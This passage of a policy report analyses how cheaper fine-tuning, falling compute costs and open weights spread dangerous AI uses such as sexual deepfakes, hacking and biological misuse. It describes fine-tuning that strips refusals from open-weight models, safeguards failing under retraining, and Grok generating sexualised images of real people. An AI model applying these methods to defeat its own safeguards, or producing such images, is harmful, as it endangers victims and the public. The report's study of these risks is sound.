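The most cited estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December. Software classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000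 to 28,000.

Not all of the 3 million images are sexual deepfakes of real people. The definition included images of people in swimwear or underwear. The researchers did not see the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not tell whether the person was real, had consented, or was already undressed in the original. The estimate also does not measure the number of victims, because one person can appear in thousands of images. A Wyoming woman has joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from her childhood photo, according to *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026).

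Few sources count both images and people, as the table shows. Ding and colleagues report the last two rows from other organisations.

| Material | Items | Different people depicted |
|---|---|---|
| "Celebrity" models on Civitai, to December 2024 (Hawkins and colleagues) | 34,439 models | Unknown |
| One 4chan board, 41 days in 2026 (Cui and colleagues) | 24,105 images and videos | 2,700 celebrities, and an unknown number of others |
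| Grok on X, 11 days (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | About 3 million sexualised images | Unknown |
| Members of the US Congress on 11 websites, 2024 | Tens of thousands of deepfakes | 26, of whom 25 were women |
| Nearly 90 schools around the world | Unknown | About 600 students |

The school figure comes closest to a count of ordinary victims, but it is almost certainly far too low because it can include only cases that came to light. Surveys can suggest too many victims, because a whole school can hear about one. In a survey cited by Hawkins and colleagues, 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

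### Who needed one picture

Most legitimate users of personalised images can supply plenty of pictures. A film studio can photograph an actor from every side, and an advertiser can do the same with a hired model. Someone who wants portraits of themselves can take 20 photographs in a few minutes. These users did benefit when the requirements fell from a large collection of pictures and hours of training to a handful of frames. Zakharov and colleagues considered the earlier requirements excessive for video calls. The further drop from 20 pictures to one saves these users little.

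A family with a single photograph of a dead relative needs a method that works from one picture, and Zakharov and colleagues showed that their system could animate old photographs and paintings. A much larger group wants to edit a picture they already have, for example to change the background, and a rule that required more than one picture would make this ordinary editing impossible. A developer can instead block requests to undress people, which would not affect most of these users, or ask for proof of consent, as some voice services do.

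### Why victims cannot use the technology to defend themselves

The person depicted in a sexual deepfake cannot use an image generator to stop an attacker from making or sharing it. Detection software does not help much either, because a deepfake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is synthetic. The users who request these images on 4chan already know this. Ding and colleagues note that the less realistic images of the 2010s were still extremely harmful.

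Lower data requirements also give platforms some help in detecting these images. Cui and colleagues trained a program on only 206 images to recognise digitally undressed photographs, and it performed perfectly on their validation data. The test was small, but it suggests that a platform could build a useful filter with little data. Such a filter cannot detect whether the person consented, and like the consent checks on voice services, it works only where a company installs it.

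Victims can try to keep their pictures away from attackers. Ding and colleagues report that schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their photographs from yearbooks. When an attacker needed 20 pictures, removing most of one's pictures could have been enough. Now a person would have to remove every picture, including those friends have posted, and give up part of their public life.

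### Removal duties and limits on apps

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic synthetic one. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. The Act also punishes threats to publish. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report a platform that misses the deadline.

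These duties can limit how far an image spreads, which matters a great deal to someone whose classmates are sharing it. But they do not stop an attacker with one photograph from making a different image in minutes. Because the new image is not an identical copy, the victim must find it and file a new request. Many victims will never know there is anything to report. Cui and colleagues found that deepfakes of non-celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared.

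The Act does not forbid making a deepfake, and it may not cover sending one privately. The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), says courts have not decided whether a message to one person counts as publishing. It also questions whether the removal duty covers deepfakes, because that part of the Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions". According to FTC advice reprinted in the Hays Post (2026), the duty does cover them. Critics also object that platforms may remove lawful pictures, with no appeal for the people who posted them.

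Criminal penalties may still deter people who can be identified. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence for a man whose crimes involved real and synthetic images and threats of violence against many victims. That is far above the maximum for a single offence under the Take It Down Act, so it is a poor guide to the likely sentence for one deepfake.

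Limits on apps act before an image exists. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs or put them in minimal clothing. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. Partial limits have worked less well. X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January, but journalists found non-paying users could still use the same model through Grok's website and mobile app. Technical restrictions on undressing people followed on 14 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

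Even a complete ban on such apps would not affect models people have already downloaded. When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Of the sexual models 4chan users shared through one archive, 63% had at some point disappeared from their original site but were still available. Most of the board's videos also came from openly downloadable models. Like consent checks for voices, an app ban would mainly stop people who will not install a model, and some of them would ask someone on a forum instead.

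Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies, while most of the rest punished individuals. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and prohibited websites and apps from letting users nudify images. xAI sued to block the law, and Masnick (2026), who condemns the apps, argues that the ban is unconstitutionally broad.

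## Fine-tuning a language model with little data and compute

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate relies on a general image model that somebody else paid to train. Likewise, anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can start with fine-tuning because the developer has already done the pretraining. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text.

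The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They later fine-tuned those models on 305 million tokens, which is unusually many for fine-tuning but still about 1,800 times fewer than in pretraining.

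### Training a small part of the model

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) describes two techniques that reduce the cost further. The first is low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in them. Low-rank adaptation leaves each matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The model then uses *W + BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one.

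Suppose *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. If *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, the correction takes only 80,000 numbers, 1,250 times fewer. The saving is larger if the user corrects only some of the model's matrices. Such a correction can't make every possible change to *W*, but it is enough for many tasks. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in which the technique cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000, to roughly 18 million. The resulting model appeared to perform as well as a fully fine-tuned one. The small add-on files that people use to depict a particular person with an image model usually contain corrections of this kind.

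Low-rank adaptation mainly saves memory. Training software usually stores several extra numbers for each parameter it changes, and this method changes few parameters. Every example still has to pass through the whole model, so training does not take 10,000 times less computation.

The unchanged parameters still take up memory. The second technique, quantization, reduces this by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 16 gigabytes at four bits. According to Chan and colleagues, the two techniques together reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15.

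The largest open-weight models still require a lot of hardware to fine-tune. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Storing them at four bits each would take 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 high-end processors, and training would require more.

### What a thousand examples can do

The amount of data needed for a useful improvement has also fallen. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model reason well. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, most of them mathematical, each with a worked solution. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices.

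Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long the model worked on each question. When the model was about to stop, their software could add the word "Wait", after which it often rechecked its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH500) and a test of PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond).

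| Model | Examples used in fine-tuning for reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Not stated | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without control of working time | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with control of working time | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's r1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On the AIME, which has only 30 questions, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15, and to 17 with the extra working time. DeepSeek's model scored higher but used 800 times as many examples. Newer models have long since passed all of these scores, but the experiment is still useful evidence of how little data a large improvement can take.

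Training on the thousand examples took little compute, but finding them required a much larger set. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's models write the solutions. They then removed the questions that either of two smaller models could already answer, and chose from the rest for variety and difficulty. Simpler ways of choosing a thousand, including picking them at random, gave AIME results around 30% worse on average. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the chosen thousand. The team published its thousand examples, so later users don't have to repeat the selection.

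The examples probably taught the model little mathematics. Only 53.6% of their solutions reached the right answer, which Muennighoff and colleagues accepted because they wanted the model to learn a way of working. The model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to reason for longer when using it. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that accuracy rises with working time mainly because the shortest limits cut answers off, and that the same rise appears in models not trained on such examples. This criticism does not affect the rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, which came before anyone controlled the working time.

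### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests needs little data, because the model can already fulfil them. Adding knowledge the model lacks is harder, because the attacker must first find text that contains it.

Tucker and colleagues' additive form, *f(d + c)*, expresses the difference. Pretraining supplies the bonus *c*, and the person who fine-tunes supplies *d*. A small *d* is enough when pretraining covered the topic well, as it was for s1, because *c* is large. If pretraining left the topic out, *c* is close to zero and the attacker has to supply almost everything.

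How hard it is to get training data depends on the subject. Chan and colleagues note that some information about chemical and biological weapons is already public. Other research is too technical for most people, but a language model can explain it to them. Some knowledge never reaches the internet, including much of the hands-on skill of laboratory work, and an attacker who approaches an expert risks being discovered by the police. A shortage of data can therefore still stop an attacker who has enough computing power and can write the training code.

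### Whether cheaper fine-tuning favours attackers

Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning reduces attackers' costs more than it helps states deter them. In their example, a small group wants to carry out a chemical attack, but will do so only if the benefit it expects, *B*, is greater than the cost, *C*, which includes effort, money and the risk of punishment.

1. *B* depends on the group's motives, which cheaper fine-tuning does not change.
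2. Cheaper fine-tuning lets more groups build a model that can coach them, which lowers *C*.
3. States could use the same techniques to catch and punish attackers, which would raise *C*, but they gain little from doing so.
4. On balance *C* falls, so more groups find an attack worthwhile.

Groups' motives probably stay much the same, but their choice of weapon may change. If coaching makes chemical attacks easier, some groups may switch to them from bombings. The number of chemical attacks would then rise by more than the total number of attacks, though the attacks might be deadlier.

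Whether more groups can build a useful model depends on what stopped them before. Chan and colleagues accept that some groups lack expertise rather than computing power. They consider writing the code a minor obstacle because many tutorials exist, but they are much less sure that attackers can get the data. They thought the models of 2023 were not yet helpful for chemical attacks, so their argument is about later models. They suggest that even modest help could matter because small mistakes can ruin an attack, as happened to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

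By 2025, fine-tuning a model the size of s1 was so cheap that the price could have stopped almost nobody. A further fall from $30 to $3 would bring in few new attackers. Chan and colleagues' argument now rests mainly on access to data, the part they were least certain about. Computing cost still matters for models as large as Kimi K3.

Chan and colleagues' case that states gain little is persuasive for chemical attacks. To deter a group, a state must be able to identify and punish attackers. They think identification fails mostly because states lack sensors in the right places, which a language model can't provide, and that punishment often fails because the attackers are in another country. Where analysis is the problem, states could already afford to build models for it.

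The case is weaker for crimes that leave a lot of text behind. A police fraud unit with thousands of unread complaints lacks the analysis a cheap model could provide, and it may not have a national government's budget. Defenders can also prevent attacks instead of punishing them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better defences, such as automated searches for software flaws, could reduce total harm even if the number of attacks rises. Their conclusion therefore holds best where attackers can get the data and defenders have few ways to prevent attacks.

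They also argue that new methods could make oversight harder. These methods let people split a training job across many ordinary computers, or combine models that different people have fine-tuned, such as one for a language and one for a task. More models could then have dangerous abilities. Testing each one properly takes money and experts, and it would be hard to require such tests of a scattered group of developers, some of them anonymous.

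#### Who else gains

Chan and colleagues concede that cheap fine-tuning has considerable benefits. Developers are unlikely to adapt a model to hundreds of minority languages, but speakers of those languages can do it themselves. They are often short of text as well as money, so lower data requirements help them a great deal. Independent researchers benefit too. One group used fine-tuning to show that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. Academic laboratories and independent safety researchers could not do such work if they had to pretrain a model first. Chan and colleagues add that wide access could keep large companies and states from gaining too much control over public information.

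Fine-tuning techniques that need little data and compute can help attackers even if rich companies benefit from them too, because an attacker usually doesn't need to catch up with a leading AI company. A fraudster needs a model good enough to deceive a victim, and a better model elsewhere does not protect that victim unless a defender is using it. Chan and colleagues also argue that poorer actors can gain an advantage over rich companies because even large developers have limited staff and attention. They pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI had 375 employees, far fewer people than the open-source community. This argument is weaker now because the companies have grown.

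### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Before releasing open weights, developers have often reported how frequently the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the model after further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models. They fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with other models.

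They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a great deal of extra training. The test therefore estimated the most a well-resourced group could achieve. They noted that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of the biology data they used.

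In biology, fine-tuning improved the model considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing requests and partly because it became more capable. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own service, by one point on one test and lost on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had created training data for that task. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a leading open-weight model with web access.

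Training the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions hardly improved its hacking skill, and its gain on harder puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. In most failures, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, and security knowledge played little part.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts in private, but an intruder making them on a live network would probably be noticed. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for finding flaws, which attackers and defenders both do, than for breaking into a network undetected.

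OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings supported the decision to release gpt-oss.

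Testing a deliberately retrained model is a clear improvement on counting refusals. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so an outside group with better data or tools might have achieved more. They also point out that comparing each new model only with existing ones could miss a gradual rise in risk. A series of releases could each be only slightly more capable than the last and still end in a dangerous model, so developers also need to consider a model's absolute level of capability.

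The study also tested a single, very rich attacker. This helps set an upper limit, but it does not show how much capability someone could add with $100 and a few hundred documents.

### Filtering the training data

If scarce data still holds attackers back, a developer can try to make them supply more of it by removing relevant data from the model's training set. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half. This made little difference, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Diminishing returns probably explain this, since halving *d* on the flat part of the curve barely lowers *f(d)*. To keep a model ignorant of a subject, a developer probably has to remove nearly all the data about it.

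O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. In another, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let some back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

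The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing topics. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, consistently fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This training took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing power would not have been a serious obstacle to an attacker. But the attacker would have needed a large specialist library, and even with one the team could not fully undo the filtering, which had removed most of *c* in *f(d + c)*.

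These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. A larger model might recover the missing knowledge from fewer documents, or infer some of it from the rest of its training data.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model the relevant text along with the question. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. That is true for an expert, but a layperson may need the model to explain a technical paper, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

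#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier reports that hacking ability rose steadily during this training because the general data included security material and the exercises included security tasks. Moonshot removed the security material and tasks but kept the general programming tasks. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), the company hoped to avoid extending the most advanced hacking capability available to anyone.

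Moonshot measured the filter's effect with tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the filter succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

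Without filtering, the new training would therefore have added about 57 percentage points, and filtering removed fewer than 10 of them. The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% versus 9.5%) but was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Filtering probably had less effect here than in biology because hacking depends heavily on general skill. A model that can read code, use tools and persist with a long task can do much of what an attacker needs even if it has seen little security material, whereas a model can't easily deduce facts about a particular virus it has never read about. The gpt-oss study fits this explanation, since that model failed mainly through weak general skills and extra security training barely helped. The missing data is also easier to find, because security researchers publish many flaws and competition puzzles.

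Filtering one model also leaves attackers free to use another. Moonshot measured a score of 85.7% on the same test for an open-weight rival from DeepSeek. Even where no open model has a given hacking ability, one may soon gain it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

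### What filtering costs defenders

Defenders often have to find a flaw and show that it can be exploited, just as an attacker would, to learn whether it is dangerous. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Removing security data makes the model less useful for that work too. The company tested only attacks, so its results do not show whether the model also became worse at repairing flaws.

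The loss is probably small for most defenders, who can switch models just as attackers can. It matters more to an organisation that cannot send its code to an outside company and must use whichever open model it can run. Such an organisation could fine-tune the model on security material, but an attacker could do the same with much of that material.

In biology, filtering may hurt defenders more than attackers, but defenders are better placed to make up the loss. O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged documents with a list of terms, then a second program approved nearly half of them, which suggests that filtering by terms alone would remove a lot of harmless science. Their test of harmless biology knowledge covered only school and college topics. They left out virology and medical genomics, which vaccine developers need, because these overlap so much with the knowledge they wanted to remove.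 A vaccine laboratory can give the model its own papers and has experts who will notice mistakes, while a novice attacker may have neither.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that keeps its weights private could filter certain knowledge out of a model, then connect the model to a database of that knowledge only for users it trusts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this because it has no way to check who is supplying the model with documents.

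## The falling compute cost of a given capability

A developer that filters its training data or keeps its weights private can hold back an attacker only until someone else can train a similar model. Rapidly falling training costs shorten that protection. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues extended the access and performance effects from data to compute. They divide this fall in cost into two parts, hardware and algorithms. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b = f_h(i)* computing operations, where *f_h* depends on the price and speed of the hardware. Algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p = f_a(b)*. Performance is therefore *f_a(f_h(i))*, so the same investment buys more performance when either the hardware or the algorithms improve.

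Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy from AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved, every nine months, the number of operations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet. Together, these rates would halve the cost of reaching that accuracy about every six and a half months. The cost actually fell from $1,000 to $5, halving about every six months, so the two rates explain the fall well.

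### Three budgets and one capability

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor who want a model with some "Capability X". Large compute investors spend heavily to build the most advanced models. Secondary actors, such as smaller companies, make significant investments but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors include individuals and academic researchers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large investor has a fixed budget of $100 million, the small company $1 million and the individual $1,000. A model with Capability X costs $600 million to train today, and the cost falls sixfold each year. None of them can afford it now. The large investor can after one year, the small company about two and a half years later, and the individual almost four years after that.

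By the time the individual can afford X, the large investor's $100 million buys training that would have cost $10 trillion when the investor first reached X. Diminishing returns make the gap in performance much smaller than the gap in spending, but the large investor is still ahead and has probably found newer capabilities.

In practice, leading developers have also increased their budgets. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million and report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers also increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, so others must wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or discover them independently. A developer with fewer resources can still come close to the leaders. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects judged that the company was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on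 "far, far fewer resources."

The leading developer's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so richer developers can hardly improve on it while poorer ones catch up. Some ceilings are practical rather than technical. For example, once a cloned voice reliably deceives a frightened relative on the telephone, a better clone helps the fraudster very little.

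Large investors in compute will usually be the first to find a dangerous capability, if they test for it. They can then warn others and use their models to build defences before attackers have the same capability. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period. Even after it ends, defenders may have better models than most attackers, which helps if, for example, a better model finds software flaws that a weaker one misses.

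A ceiling removes that second advantage, although a rich defender can still run more copies of its model. Even without a ceiling, a better model may not help the defender enough in a field that favours attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker model.

### From $100 million to $1,000

If the cost of training a model to a given capability halves every nine months, an individual with $1,000 would have to wait about 12 years to train a model that costs $100 million today. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 16.6 halvings.

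The nine-month rate comes from image recognition. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves faster, about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain would take about 6.4 years. Cheaper hardware shortens both forecasts.

| Assumed improvement | Time for the cost to halve | Time from $100 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, at the image-recognition rate | 9 months | 12.5 years |
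| The same, with hardware doubling every two years | 6.5 months | 9.1 years |
| Algorithms, at sixfold a year | 4.6 months | 6.4 years |
| The same, with hardware doubling every two years | 3.9 months | 5.4 years |

The starting price is realistic, and perhaps high for some recent models. Anthropic put the training cost of Claude Sonnet 3.7 at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI (quoted in Willison, 2025).

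Recent evidence suggests that these rates may be out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a company spends more on training, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, but the acceleration is a good reason not to extend an old trend for a decade.

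Other factors make the wait longer for people with small budgets. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a very large run 4 times as efficient but a small one only 1.1 times as efficient. An average taken from the largest companies may therefore overstate how much an individual gains. The individual also needs training data and the skill to manage the training, which the $1,000 does not cover.

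### When someone publishes the weights

These forecasts matter much less if an attacker can download a model instead of training one. In the example above, the individual gets Capability X as soon as the small company trains a model and publishes its weights, almost four years before the individual could afford to train such a model. After that, the individual pays only to run the model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability, and counted the days between them. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in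 November, and it grows each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

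Benchmarks with public questions may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers prepare their models for tests they can see. If so, private benchmarks may better indicate how a model would handle an attacker's own task.

Open-weight models also lag the frontier by months on hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of about four months on short tasks and almost seven on a simulated multi-step attack. Through most of 2025, it had measured six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and a newer model, so the two results do not show whether the gap has widened since.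 These estimates are all far shorter than the five years or more it would take for training to become affordable.

#### What running a model costs

AISI also compared the cost of running the models. One long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model from several months earlier. The estimated cost was $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

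A real attack can cost more. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports spending about $1,000 on computing for each successful attack on a version of the Firefox browser, using the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The training forecast ends at the same sum, but an attacker could already spend it on a successful attack within months of the model's release.

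However, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same on Chrome without success. The $1,000 is therefore closer to the cost of repeating an attack than to the cost of developing one.

The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are far too big to run on a home computer, so most users have to rent computing power. A hosting company could in principle notice misuse, although none stopped Ament and colleagues.

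Nobody else can monitor a model that runs on its user's own machine. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor matched the most advanced models within a year. By November 2026, Willison was running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 14 gigabytes. An attacker who wants complete privacy may therefore have to wait longer than one willing to rent computing power, but probably not for many years.

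### Rules that count operations

Some governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The US AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

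Falling requirements weaken any fixed compute threshold. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer can use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ to train about 15 months earlier. If the compute required instead halves every nine months, this takes two and a half years. The newer model is just as capable, but a rule set at 10²⁶ operations does not apply to it.

Such a rule could still be useful if it covered the leading models, since dangerous capabilities usually appear in them first. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. These include some of the most advanced models of their time. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed some leading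 models from the start, as well as later copies of them.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum user calls this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replies that "most" doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having exceeded 10²⁶, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. How much they need is the right question, but outsiders can only guess at the answer while companies keep most of their figures private.

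A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would have to oversee many more developers, most of them harmless. Even with the threshold fixed at 10²⁵ operations, Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed it by the end of 2028. A lower threshold might still miss specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ operations, according to Pilz and colleagues.

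Another option is to limit performance directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

A limit on loss applies to *p* instead of *b*, so better algorithms do not weaken it as they weaken a limit on operations. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A model could become much better at hacking during that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same. The limit would also bind only the companies that agreed to it.

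### Using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that if a capability will eventually spread whatever the leaders do, society can prepare for it. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". As costs fall, preventing the capability from spreading would require controls on more and more people, so she prefers to use that time to make society harder to harm. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, also recommend preparation, but think governments may sometimes need to restrict access to compute to gain more time.

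Anthropic tried to use such a delay in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, so the company gave it only to selected defenders at first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within five months, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks.

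Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Their comparison does not mean that the two models are equally good. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. Still, the defenders had only months when they could be confident that few attackers had a similar tool.

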